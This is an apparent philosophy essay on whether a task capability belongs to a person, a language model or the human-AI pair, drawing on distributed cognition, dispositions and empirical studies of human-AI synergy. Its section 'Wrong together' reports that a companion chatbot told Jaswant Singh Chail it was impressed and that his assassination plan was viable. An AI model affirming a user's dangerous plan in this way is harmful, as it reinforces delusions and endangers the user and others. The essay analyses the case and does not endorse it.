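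Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, use the approach to study writing with a language model. They reviewed 28 papers, mostly about how people write together. In a well-known older account, a writer moves back and forth between planning, writing and reviewing. Yukita and colleagues argue that when a model does the writing, this becomes planning, delegating and reviewing. They think writers lose something in this change, because people work out much of what they think while composing sentences. They cite an experiment in which students who had written essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them afterwards.

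If they are right, giving the writing to the model also affects how the person reviews. Testing how well she edits her own text wouldn't show how well the pair checks its work. Yukita and colleagues suggest having the model write short pieces that she inspects as she goes. They have sketched tools for this but not tested them.

These cases differ from the ship, where every step is easy and the achievement lies in how the steps fit together. In the librarian's dialogue, most of the difficulty is in one step, from her message to the program, and the trace doesn't show what happens during that step. Lookup leaves little to trace, and in delegation nearly the whole trace runs through the model and its harness. Hutchins's method works for all three cases, but it supports crediting the pair as a whole much more in dialogue than in delegation.

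### Control and teamwork

Engineers and psychologists have developed similar ideas for practical reasons. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study people working with complex machinery, use the term "joint cognitive system" for people and machines that together keep something under control. To decide what belongs to the system, we first identify what has to stay within limits. In the cockpit, the plane's speed must suit the shape of its wings, so the system includes whatever keeps the speed right for that shape.

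Keeping the catalogue accurate for a year would be a better example of control than merging the files in an afternoon, because the merging ends when the catalogue is finished. The librarian and the model would have to notice and fix problems as new books arrive, donors change their minds and the provider updates the model. They could do this badly even if they were good at merging files.

Nancy Cooke and colleagues defend interactive team cognition, the view that a team's cognition is something the team does and that researchers should measure it at the level of the team. Measuring what each member knows and combining the results would miss some differences between teams. For example, two librarians might know the same rules and use the same model, but one mentions the rules at the start and the other mentions each rule only after the model breaks it.

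Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, proposes interaction as the main unit of analysis for AI systems that create with people, because scoring only the finished product hides how the person and the system adapted to each other. This is a good reason to record the process, but evaluators still need to score the product, since a lively, responsive conversation can produce a bad catalogue.

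### Why stop at the pair?

The librarian's messages travel to a data centre, where computers run the model. Other people trained it on text by many authors. If passing information back and forth makes the librarian and the model one system, why not include the data centre, the trainers and the authors? Any collection of things can be called a unit, so calling the pair a unit may seem to tell us nothing.

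The usual answer to where a cognitive system ends is that it depends on what we are trying to explain. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh define the limits of a cognitive process by how its elements work together, not by whether they are in the same place. In his encyclopedia article, Hutchins adopts the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's rule of drawing the boundary so that nothing is left inexplicable. This usually means drawing it where little information crosses.

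To explain why the first catalogue merged the donated reprint, we need the librarian's knowledge, her message and the program. We can leave out the data centre, because it would have worked the same way if she had mentioned the donors. To explain why each reply took a minute, we need the data centre and can leave out the donors.

The trainers are harder to place, because the two parts of the rule give different results for them. No information passed between them and the librarian that afternoon, which suggests leaving them out. But without them we can't explain why the model can program. The speed cards in the cockpit raise the same problem, since somebody worked out those speeds long before the flight. Hutchins counts the booklet as part of the cockpit's memory, but he doesn't count the people who compiled it as part of the cockpit. He also says that cognition can be spread over time, so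 that the products of earlier work change what happens later. We could similarly include the model in the librarian's system and treat its training as part of the system's history.

Once we have chosen a question, the choice of unit is not arbitrary, but we can no longer say that the pair is the system for every question. The ledger of gifts explains more of the final catalogue than most of what the model learned in training. During an overnight delegation, almost nothing passes between the librarian and the model, so by Bateson's rule the boundary would fall between them. The right unit can also change within a single job. Blomberg quotes Hutchins as saying that the active system changes as the task changes, and that a sequence of tasks involves a sequence of systems.

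This makes it awkward to credit a pair with a capability, because a capability should last for more than one step of a job. The best response is probably to choose the task first and define it broadly enough to include the whole afternoon. An evaluator can then ask what is needed to explain success at that task, which may be more or less than one person and one model.

### From a useful unit to a capability

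Hutchins may have shown only that studying the bridge or the cockpit as a whole is convenient. Blomberg distinguishes several relevant claims in Hutchins's work. One is that a group of people with their equipment is a computational system that cognitive science should study. Another amounts to extended cognition. The strongest is that the group can be an agent of some kind, with its own memory, perception and reasoning. Hutchins describes the navigation team as detecting errors, remembering, and even showing confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

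Critics of extended cognition can accept that such groups compute. Blomberg says that Adams and Aizawa regard Hutchins's work as a theory of naturally occurring computation. Rupert allows that these groups may be computational systems of a sort, but sees no benefit in calling them cognitive. Mark Perry, who is more sympathetic to the approach, treats it as a tool for analysing systems and regards their boundaries as artificial. Blomberg finds Hutchins inconsistent on this, but notes that Hutchins defends applying words like "remembering" literally to a group.

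We may not need to settle this dispute just to know whether the group has a capability. Harding and Sharadin's example of the atmosphere showed that a thing doesn't have to think to be able to do something. If a navigation team reliably finds the ship's position when it tries to, then the team can find it, even if all the thinking takes place in the sailors' heads.

A trace of one successful job helps rule out coincidence. We can see how the donor rule reached the catalogue, so we know that the reprints didn't end up separate by luck. But one success doesn't show that the pair is reliable, just as one correct verdict doesn't show that Kevin can recognise Ming vases. To test reliability, we would still have to give the pair more catalogues.

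The group also has to be trying to do something. Blomberg reports that Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who study how people use computers, think distributed cognition suits highly structured systems with an overall goal. Without such a goal, they say, it is hard to interpret what a system does as solving a problem. Hollan and Hutchins say that a goal can belong to an institution without belonging to any individual in it. The navy may want the ship's position fixed whatever the sailors want. The librarian and the model have no institution of their own, and the librarian set their goal for the afternoon. Their joint work can still be directed at that goal, but someone who thinks an ability belongs to whoever sets the goal could credit the ability to her.

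### Who knows the result?

The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts that cognition may be distributed, but holds that only people can know things. On this view, the cockpit may compute the speeds, but only the pilots can know them. If someone opens the booklet at the wrong page, the cockpit will produce the wrong speeds, and we can explain the error without attributing a false belief to the cockpit itself.

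Giere's position fits the librarian's case well. The librarian and the model produced the catalogue together, and she knows from checking it that it keeps donated reprints separate. We can credit the pair with merging the files without saying that the pair knows anything about books.

Delegation is a harder case, because when the job finishes overnight, nobody has looked at the catalogue it produced. If models don't know things, then nobody yet knows whether the catalogue is right, even if it is. Giere could accept this, since a machine can also print a correct answer that no one has read. But it means that a system can get something right without any person knowing that it is right, and this is most likely when the person does least.

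### Wrong together

When a person and a tool work out answers together, they can also make mistakes together, as Lucy Osler discusses in *Hallucinating with AI*. She imagines a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot that stores his past conversations. He asks it to remind him of his favourite places in New York, and it includes a museum that doesn't exist. He then goes looking for a place he seems to remember. Osler says the error belongs to the whole process by which he remembers, not only to the chatbot's output.

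Osler is more interested in cases where the error comes from the person. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had told a companion chatbot called Sarai that he was an assassin. It said it was impressed and assured him his plan was viable. He was found to be suffering from psychosis. Osler argues that his delusional thinking was distributed across him and the chatbot. The chatbot helped him record and develop his plans, as a journal might, but it also seemed like another person who agreed with him.

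This exchange differs from the navigation team's work mainly in where the information came from. The third bearing is a useful check because it comes from another landmark, whereas the chatbot's information about Chail's life came from Chail. The chatbot's agreement was more like drawing the same line on the chart twice, which makes the position look more certain without adding evidence. Osler expects the problem to persist even if models become better at checking facts, because they have little way to check what people tell them about their own lives.

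Someone who prefers embedded cognition could object that the delusion was Chail's rather than distributed, and that the chatbot reinforced it. Osler allows that readers who reject distributed cognition can still accept much of what she says about the harm. Giere's distinction suggests another description, in which Chail and the chatbot developed the plan together but only Chail believed in it. The case is good evidence that an exchange can produce and strengthen errors, but weaker evidence that a pair can be deluded.

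The librarian could run into a milder version of the same problem. Suppose she wrongly remembers that one collection was a gift and tells the model so. It writes a program that keeps those books separate. The catalogue looks right to her when she inspects it, because she relies on the same mistaken memory. She and the model agree, and one of them would have to check the ledger to find the mistake.

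## When a whole has a capability that its parts lack

Something can have a capability without being a cognitive system, as the example of the atmosphere showed. The same goes for a person and a machine together. A crane and its operator can lift a steel beam onto a roof, though neither can do this alone.

Being one cognitive system isn't enough, either. Even if Otto and his notebook form one cognitive system, it would be odd to credit that system with adding three and four, which Otto can do in his head without the notebook. A well-integrated system can also fail at a task, as the librarian and the model do when they both rely on her mistaken memory of a gift. To find out which capabilities belong to a whole, we need a test that compares the whole with its parts on a particular task.

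### A battery, a wire and a socket

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, propose such a test. It concerns dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when someone drops it. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, which is close to a capability. On their account, a disposition belongs to a system when three things are true:

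1. No smaller part of the system has the disposition.
2. The system as a whole has it.
3. Someone could change the system so that the disposition doesn't show, but without such a change it does show in some conditions.

Their example is a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. If someone screws in a bulb, it lights. The battery can produce a current, but the current won't reach a bulb without the wire and the socket. The wire can carry a current only if something produces one, and the socket can pass on only what it receives. No single part or pair of parts can light a bulb, but the complete circuit can. If someone short-circuits it, the bulb stays dark, but it lights when nobody interferes.

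Philosophers call something a "fink" if it blocks a disposition just when the disposition should show. Barack and Jaegle argue that nothing can be its own fink. Suppose we claim that the battery alone can light bulbs, but no bulb lights when we try it. We can't save the claim by adding that the battery has the disposition but also blocks it, so we must conclude that we picked the wrong system. Barack and Jaegle call this the autofink test.

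The difficult requirement for the librarian and the model is that neither can do the job alone. Whether they meet it depends on how we describe the job. She could merge the catalogues by hand in a few months, but not in an afternoon. Given only the two files, the model wrongly merges the donated reprint with the ordinary edition. But it may succeed without her if somebody puts the donor rule in its instructions, which are just another background condition on Harding and Sharadin's analysis.

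If the task is to merge two catalogues according to written rules, the model may have the capability by itself. But suppose the task is to merge them in an afternoon, the way this library would want, and nobody has written the rules down. Neither the librarian nor the model can do that alone, but together they can. They also meet the requirement about changes, because the catalogue comes out wrong if an experimenter secretly deletes the donor rule from their conversation.

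But they also used a ledger of gifts and a computer to run the program, and would have failed without them. The autofink test can't settle whether the ledger is part of what has the capability, because it doesn't distinguish a part of the system from something outside that the system needs. Barack and Jaegle, who call this problem "profound", point out that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant.

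To deal with this, they add a second condition, which excludes from the system anything the agent needs for nearly every type of task, such as oxygen. Something needed only for tasks of a certain type can still be part of the system. They don't claim that the two conditions settle every case.

Under this condition, a language model can be part of the system if the librarian uses it only for catalogues. If she comes to use it for budgets, letters and everything else, it starts to look like oxygen, and the condition awkwardly excludes it. The coupling conditions, by contrast, favour a resource that she uses constantly. One solution is to count the running conversation as the part, because a conversation about donors does not help with the budget. Another is to treat the model as a second agent, because Barack and Jaegle take the agent as given and apply the condition only to its surroundings.

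### Would anything have a capability of its own?

Barack and Jaegle also defend a much stronger thesis, that intelligence always belongs to an agent in a context and never to an agent alone. In their version of the Otto story, Otto has no notebook, but he eventually reaches a museum in Manhattan because the streets form a regular grid and even taking random turns will get him there. Notto has a notebook and arrives sooner. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there is no grid, and can't find his way back to his car. All three have Alzheimer's disease, so Barack and Jaegle attribute the differences in what they can do to the notebook and the streets, and conclude that "every agent alone is an autofink".

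If the librarian lacks the capability because she depends on her surroundings, then nothing we normally test has a capability of its own. Kevin can't tell Ming vases from forgeries in the dark, so the ability would belong to Kevin in a lit room. A language model can't answer questions without software to run it, so its abilities would belong to the model with its software. The same reasoning applies to the pair. The librarian and the model need electricity, two catalogues and a library that has rules about donors, so the capability would belong to the pair in its library.

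Barack and Jaegle answer that we can keep saying "A is intelligent" as shorthand for "A in context X is intelligent". But then "the model can do it" is as acceptable a shorthand as "the pair can do it".

They also consider the worry that every small change in context would create a new bearer, so that we couldn't compare Otto with his notebook in the morning and Otto with his notebook in the evening. Their reply uses the equation of a straight line, *y* = *mx* + *b*. If *x* changes, we move along the same line, but if *m* or *b* changes, we get a different one. Similarly, some features of a context can change while the agent-in-context stays the same, and others can't. They decline to say which are which, so we still have to decide what to hold fixed, as we did with Harding and Sharadin's rule about evaluations.

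I think we can keep the test without the thesis. Salt dissolves in water, but we call the salt soluble, not the salt and water together. The definition of a capability already refers to suitable conditions, so the thing that has the capability can depend on those conditions without including them.

Another of their examples shows that the test needs a standard of success. In the year 3000, George makes tool parts by pushing buttons in an automated factory. When he stops paying attention, the factory goes on making parts, but less efficiently. The factory can therefore succeed alone if the standard is making any parts at all. But if the standard is a rate that the factory reaches only with George's help, neither can meet it alone. Evaluators usually measure success as a percentage of problems solved, so whether a pair passes the test can depend on the percentage we require.

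### More than a sum

The philosopher William Wimsatt offers a more detailed way to ask whether a whole has something its parts lack. He starts from properties that are mere sums, such as the weight of a pile of books. A property of this kind meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same if we rearrange the parts or exchange them for similar ones.
2. If we add or remove parts, it changes only in amount.
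3. It stays the same if we take the whole apart and put it back together.
4. The parts don't help or hinder one another in producing it.

The more of these conditions a property fails, and the worse it fails them, the further it is from being a sum. Wimsatt calls such properties emergent, even if we can explain exactly how the parts produce them.

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) use this idea in *Recognizing group cognition* to argue that groups can think. They review studies of group memory and problem solving. In these studies, dense interaction makes members more alike in some ways and more different in others, which changes how well the group solves problems. They conclude that groups have cognitive capacities that depend on how the members are organised and exceed the sum of the members' capacities.

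In the dialogue about catalogues, the librarian and the model fail all four of Wimsatt's conditions. They can't exchange roles, because she can't program and it has no information about the donors. If we remove her, we get a complete catalogue with mistakes in it, rather than half of a correct one. If each took half of the books and worked separately, they would miss every duplicate with one entry in each half. They also help each other, since she didn't notice that she had to explain the donor rule until she saw what the first program had done.

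The battery, wire and socket fail Wimsatt's conditions too, because they light a bulb only in the right arrangement, and no one thinks a circuit has a mind. So failing them can show that a capability depends on organisation, but not that the organised thing is thinking. Theiner and colleagues would reply that they discuss capacities we already call cognitive, such as remembering. They say that anyone who rejects group cognition on principle must explain why cognition should be limited to individuals.

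*Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* mainly criticizes their paper, and denies that any existing form of distributed problem solving gives us reason to think that the group itself is an agent with its own beliefs and goals. That may be right, but the argument for the pair can still hold, because it requires only a shared capability and not a group mind.

### How far picking can go

There is a less interesting way for a pair to do better than its members. Suppose the person solves 30 per cent of a set of problems and the model solves 50 per cent. Suppose also that their successes are independent, so that knowing whether one of them solved a problem tells us nothing about whether the other did. Each tries every problem alone, and then someone who always recognises a correct answer picks between the two attempts. This fails only when both attempts are wrong, so the proportion of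 problems solved is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

On average, out of 100 problems, the person and the model both solve 15, only the person solves another 15, only the model solves 35, and neither solves the remaining 35.

A pair that scores 65 per cent therefore shows synergy, since it beats the model's 50 per cent. But we could get the same score from two separate attempts and a perfect judge. If the pair scores 80 per cent, it must have solved at least 15 problems that neither would have solved alone. Some of its success came from working together, perhaps because one gave the other a hint, or because each did the part that the other couldn't.

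This calculation holds only if the person's successes are independent of the model's. Perfect picking would reach 30 + 50 = 80 per cent if the person solved only problems that the model got wrong, but it would stay at 50 if she solved only problems that the model also got right. So an evaluator has to give both of them the same problems separately and record how many problems both solve.

The evaluator should also count attempts, because a pair that made ten attempts over an afternoon has an unfair advantage over a model that made one. Suppose the model solves half the problems on one try. If it tried each problem twice, and the tries were independent, a perfect judge choosing between its answers would score 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent without the person. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real score would be lower.

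### Picking is also a skill

When the pair has to choose between two answers, some part of it must judge which is right, and judges are rarely perfect. In the example, the choice matters only for the 50 problems that exactly one of the two has solved. If the judge picks the right answer for a proportion *q* of these, the pair solves 15 + 50*q* problems out of 100. With a coin toss, *q* is 0.5 and the pair solves 40, which is fewer than the model solves alone. Always picking the model's answer would be right for 70 per cent of the 50 problems, so the pair does better than the model only if the judge is right more often than that.

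Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested picking with simulated chess teams. They started from a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which people and chess programs could enter together as "centaurs". Centaur teams consistently took first place, even though the programs were already better than any human. The players said it helped to know when the program's judgement was better than their own.

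Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such a team by combining two chess programs of similar strength. Maia had learned to imitate human players, and Leela had learned by playing against itself. When the two proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, chose one. Each team played 1,000 games against another chess engine and scored one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
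|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, chess expert as manager | 0.478 to 0.501 |
| Team, manager trained only on the results of games | 0.544 |
| Team, near-perfect manager that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.799 |

The expert was a strong chess engine that would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves at its deepest setting. As a manager, it used only a small part of what the team had to offer, and making it stronger hardly helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it chose moves that would be good if an expert played the rest of the game, but Maia and Leela had to play it. The manager trained on results did better without seeing which moves the two had proposed, so knowing a subject well is different from knowing which partner to rely on.

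No people took part in the experiment, and a person who works with a model usually has to be both partner and manager. But the experiment helps answer who has the capability. If the person does the picking, the pair contains everything it needs. If an automatic check does it, such as tests that a program has to pass, then by Barack and Jaegle's test the check is also part of the system, and the person and the model are only part of what succeeds.

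### Do pairs show synergy?

For a long time the best evidence was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, which is augmentation, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23, so there was no synergy.

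The average combined two opposite results. Margondai and colleagues report that combinations scored 0.46 above the better partner when that partner was the human, and 0.54 below it when that partner was the AI. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, combinations were also more promising for creating content. But Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of those they found tested older systems that classify or predict rather than generate text.

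Margondai and colleagues cite a trial of GPT-4 with an even less encouraging result. Physicians who could use the model had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and physicians who couldn't had 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians hardly benefited from access to a model that was better at the task than they were.

People may need to learn which answers to trust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. It found tentative evidence of higher synergy in the studies that gave this feedback. When the AI explained its answers, synergy was positive with feedback and negative without it. This fits the idea that choosing which answers to trust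 is a separate skill, since an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who hasn't learned how often the AI's explanations are misleading.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. AI agents find and read the studies, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new papers appear. The first release includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where the researchers had also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The old figure of 0.23 lies inside that interval, so we can't conclude that the shortfall has grown, but generative AI hasn't removed it.

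Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the work, such as by taking different subtasks. This is some evidence against the idea in Tong (2026), *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, that lasting gains come when AI works as an internalised part of a person's cognition. The teams that did better in the meta-analysis seem more like colleagues with separate jobs. However, the result is exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may differ from the others in other ways too. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work, 30 papers at each stage.

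A negative average doesn't rule out pairs that have a capability their members lack. The experiments varied enormously, and each one compares group averages, whereas a capability belongs to a particular person and model together. Some pairs may show strong synergy in an experiment where the average pair shows none. But when a pair does worse on a task than its model does alone, we have no reason to attribute the capability to the pair, however closely the two work together.

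### Problems made for pairs

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) looks for synergy between people and AI using 45 templates for programming problems designed to need both partners. It cites Hutchins's work on distributed cognition as a reason to treat the human–AI pair as the unit of analysis. Vague requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation are meant to make the problems hard for models, while tedious work, unfamiliar algorithms and a 60-minute limit are meant to make them hard for people.

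The participants were 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used AI to write code. Each solved two problems alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and colleagues also had Copilot work without a person, using the models it offered in July 2025.

Claude Sonnet 4's score when working alone was a poor predictor of how much it would help people. People alone solved 18.89 per cent of the problems, the model alone solved 0.67 per cent, and people working with it solved 31.11 per cent. When a researcher stepped in to fix the model's purely procedural failures, its score alone rose to 2.89 per cent.

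We can check whether picking could explain the joint result. If the person and the model succeed independently, perfect picking would give 1 − 0.8111 × 0.9711, or about 21 per cent, using the higher of the model's two scores. Even if they never solved the same problem, perfect picking couldn't exceed the sum of their scores. The table compares that upper limit with what the pairs achieved.

| Difficulty | Person alone | Model alone, with procedural help | Most that picking could give | Person with model |
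|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 2.7% | 16.0% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 6.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 23.3% |
| All | 18.9% | 2.9% | 21.8% | 31.1% |

The pairs did barely better than ideal picking on the easy problems, but they solved more than twice as many of the hard ones as picking could explain. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another central algorithm. They presumably then had to fit it to requirements that the model had failed to work out by itself, and this combination may explain the extra solutions.

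The percentages for hard problems come from few attempts, though. People alone succeeded in 2 of 30, and people with the model in 7 of 30. Over all the problems, the confidence interval for the joint score runs from 22.5 to 41.3 per cent, so its lower end is only just above the highest score that picking could give. Some of the gain may also have come from speed. A person who ran out of time alone might have finished in three hours, in which case the pair's advantage is that it can finish within the hour.

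Luo and colleagues also deliberately chose problems that models usually fail. They accepted a template only if their baseline model solved at most 5 per cent of the template's test problems and each of the other leading models solved at most 10 per cent. So the model's low score is partly a result of how they selected the problems, and we can't infer from the study how common such problems are in ordinary work. It does show that such problems existed for the models of mid-2025.

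### When the model gets stronger

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a problem needs collaboration depends on the model, and that better models may solve some of these problems alone. The pair would still succeed, but the model would then have the capability too.

In the picking example, the room for synergy can shrink quickly if the model improves while the person continues to solve 30 per cent of the problems, independently of the model.

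| Model alone | Perfect picking | Possible gain over the model | How often a judge must pick correctly to beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 15 points | More than 70% |
| 80% | 86% | 6 points | More than 90% |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points | More than 98% |

The last column again counts only the problems that exactly one of them has solved. When the model solves 95 per cent, the person is rarely right where the model is wrong, and she has to recognise those few occasions almost without error. If she overrules the model slightly too often, the pair does worse than the model alone. The chess teams followed this pattern. When Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions and kept Maia the same, the realistic managers soon stopped producing any synergy. The near-perfect manager, which could not have played in a real game, still found moves where the weaker partner could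 help.

These calculations assume that both partners attempt the same whole problem. The librarian, however, supplied a fact about donors that the model had no way of knowing, rather than writing a program of her own. A better programmer would have needed that fact just as much. A stronger model might avoid the first failed attempt by asking her about gifts before writing any code, but it would still need her answer unless someone had already given it access to the library's rules and the ledger.

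## Whether the capability is the person's, the model's or the pair's

Even if the librarian and the model can merge catalogues that neither could merge alone, extended cognition isn't grounds for attributing the capability to the pair. Clark and Chalmers attribute the belief about the museum's address to Otto, not to a third thing made up of Otto and his notebook. Near the end of their paper they suggest that Otto himself is an extended system, part organism and part outside resource, but even then Otto is the only believer.

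Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe a general pattern in which we credit something with a capacity that relies on resources outside it. Who has a capacity is therefore a separate question from what it depends on. Otto's belief can depend on his notebook and still be his, because attributing it to him explains why he walks to 53rd Street.

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. If A is a person and E is an AI system, A[E] is the person extended by the system, while A+E is a collective of two agents. The paper uses A[E] when the system isn't autonomous. Its example is a taxi driver who always has a navigation app on. She finds her way around the city very well with the app, but would have almost no navigation skill without it. The driver is the only agent, because the app isn't autonomous.

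Telakivi and colleagues also distinguish whether a tool is part of someone's thinking from whether it is part of the agent. The librarian's thinking might therefore include the model even if she, as the agent, does not. On either view, the natural conclusion is that the librarian can do it. The conclusion that the pair can do it requires A+E, which fits distributed cognition instead.

### The case for the person

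The best argument for attributing the capability to the librarian relies on the distinction between general and specific abilities, and doesn't require an extended mind. A tennis champion who has left her racket at home still has the general ability to play tennis, but not the specific ability to play right now. Harding and Sharadin draw the same distinction with baseball, where being able to hit a home run is different from being able to hit one on the next pitch.

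The librarian's access to the model is like the champion's racket. She can merge the catalogues this afternoon only if she has it, but she doesn't forget anything when the service is down. This is compatible with the view that her thinking stays inside her head.

Someone might object that an ability can't depend so heavily on something outside the person who has it. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, holds that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two things exactly alike on the inside, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who will cast a spell to save a certain glass if anyone strikes it. The glass wouldn't break, but it is still fragile, because it is exactly like other fragile glasses from the same production line. Similarly, two librarians could be exactly alike on the inside even though only one has an account with the company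 that provides the model. If Lewis is right, they have the same dispositions, so an ability that only one of them has can't be a disposition of hers.

Other philosophers think that some dispositions are not intrinsic. A key that opens a certain door can no longer open it once somebody changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. We still say the power belonged to the key rather than to the key and lock together. Jennifer McKitrick defends extrinsic dispositions with a definition and six examples, according to Park, who disputes her case.

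Someone who thinks the capability is the librarian's doesn't have to settle this. Both librarians have the general ability to merge catalogues by working with a model, and that ability can be intrinsic. Only the one with an account has the specific ability to do it today.

A more serious objection is that access makes abilities too easy to have. Someone with a phone and enough money can get a letter translated into Hungarian, but that doesn't mean she can translate into Hungarian. If access to the model were enough, the librarian's neighbour could merge the catalogues too, and we would learn nothing about the librarian from hearing that she can do it.

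The librarian's advantage over her neighbour is closer to a skill. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, distinguishes skills from mere abilities. People learn skills for particular tasks and have some control over when and how they use them. Anyone with good eyesight can look at an x-ray, but finding a tumour in one takes training. Stuart argues that scientists can use AI to increase their own skills, whether they treat it as a tool or as a collaborator.

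By this standard, the librarian contributed a good deal. She noticed the missing reprint, worked out which rule the program had broken, and put that rule into words. Stuart adds that a skill is more developed if it persists when the surroundings change. If she would have done just as well with another company's model, that is a reason to credit her.

But Stuart is interested in skills that take praiseworthy effort, which a capability doesn't require. We can see what is in front of us, for example, without having achieved anything. Telakivi and colleagues describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who is trying not to lash out at his teammates. He gets a smartwatch that warns him when an anxiety attack is coming, and he behaves much better. They ask whether he deserves as much credit now that self-control takes less effort. Whether or not he does, he can now stay calm during training. Similarly,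 if the neighbour reliably succeeds at something with the model's help, she can do it with that help, even if she only pastes in the question.

### The case for the model

The librarian wrote a few messages in plain English, and the model wrote every line of the program. Explaining the donor rule could be another way to draw out a capability the model already has, like giving it worked examples. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success under only one set of background conditions, and that set might include a helpful librarian.

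The problem with this argument is that a user can put almost anything into a prompt. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function that turns a query into an input for the model, so the function itself could compute the answer. Suppose a model can't add, but its user can. If she works out each sum and tells the model which number to output, the model gives the right answer every time.

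Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying should prevent us from crediting this model with addition, but whether it does depends on how we run their test. Call the query *q*, the user's message *u(q)*, and the model's output *M(u(q))*. If the query is 23 + 34, the user writes "What is 23 + 34? Output 57." To test whether the model is trying to add, we change 23 to 24, which we could do in either the query or the message.

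If we change the query before she sees it, she works out the new sum and writes "What is 24 + 34? Output 58." The model outputs 58, so the output has changed as it should. If we only reword the query, she still tells the model to output 57, and the output stays the same. The model passes both parts of the test, although it can't add.

Or we could change the number in the question after she has written her message, leaving her instruction alone. The model then receives "What is 24 + 34? Output 57," outputs 57 and fails the test. Harding and Sharadin treat their own example of a user who demands 57 this way, so their condition does block the false credit if the tester makes the change after the user has finished writing.

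The first version of the test is still useful as a test of the pair, because it shows that the user and the model together respond to the right things. In this example the pair can add, but only because the user can. Where testers make their changes therefore determines whose capability they are testing.

Most prompts are somewhere between a bare question and a full solution. The table shows what we might expect if the librarian prompts the model in four different ways and we then swap in two other files from the same library without changing her prompts.

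| What she writes | What happens with the new files | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|
| "Merge entries for the same book" | Donated reprints lose their entries again | Merging by author and title |
| The donor rule, with the ledger of gifts attached | Donated reprints keep their entries | Merging according to the rule |
| A list of forty entries to separate | The list is about books that aren't in the files | Following her corrections |
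| The finished catalogue, with a request to print it | The old catalogue comes out | Copying |

The second row is the strongest case for saying the capability is the model's. There the model has the rule and the ledger, and it can apply them to files the librarian had never seen when she wrote the prompt. Stating the rules of a job is different from doing it. A human programmer would also need to be told about the donors, and nobody would take that as evidence that the programmer couldn't program.

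But the librarian started with the first row, and realised that she had to mention donors only after she saw the result. Harding and Sharadin's prompting strategy depends only on the query, whereas her second message also depended on the model's first attempt. We could loosen the definition to let background conditions respond to what the model does, but the background would then include somebody who finds the model's mistakes and explains how to fix them. If a complex enough chain of automated prompts makes a new model, as Harding and Sharadin think, it would be odd to treat a person who does the same job better as mere background.

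A defender of the model could make a narrower claim. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are specific to the place where people use a model. In their example, a model that has memorised its answers lacks the general ability but has a specific one wherever nobody asks it anything new. The model might likewise have a specific ability to merge catalogues in a library whose staff always explain the rules. That could be true and useful to know, but the model would lose the ability if the library replaced its staff with people who didn't know the rules, so the ability is partly a fact about the staff.

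### When the model is the one extended

Smart and colleagues ask whether a language model, rather than a person, can be extended by resources outside it. They built a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They collected 58 of his publications, nearly 980,000 words, and divided them into short passages. When someone asks Digital Andy a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning, adds them to the prompt, and sends everything to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The collection might play the same role for the model as the notebook does for Otto.

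One difficulty is that the model had already learned something about Clark in training. When Smart and colleagues switched off the search and told the model to impersonate him, some of its answers were still reasonable. They call this the redundancy problem. They imagine that Inga remembers the museum's address but looks it up in a notebook anyway, and conclude that if she really relies on the notebook, it doesn't matter that she could have done without it. Similarly, a person may multiply 777 by 999 on paper even though she could do it in her head.

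In the multiplication example, her use of the paper might be extended thinking, but she already had the ability to multiply those numbers. So even a clear case of extended thinking may not produce a new capability to assign to anyone.

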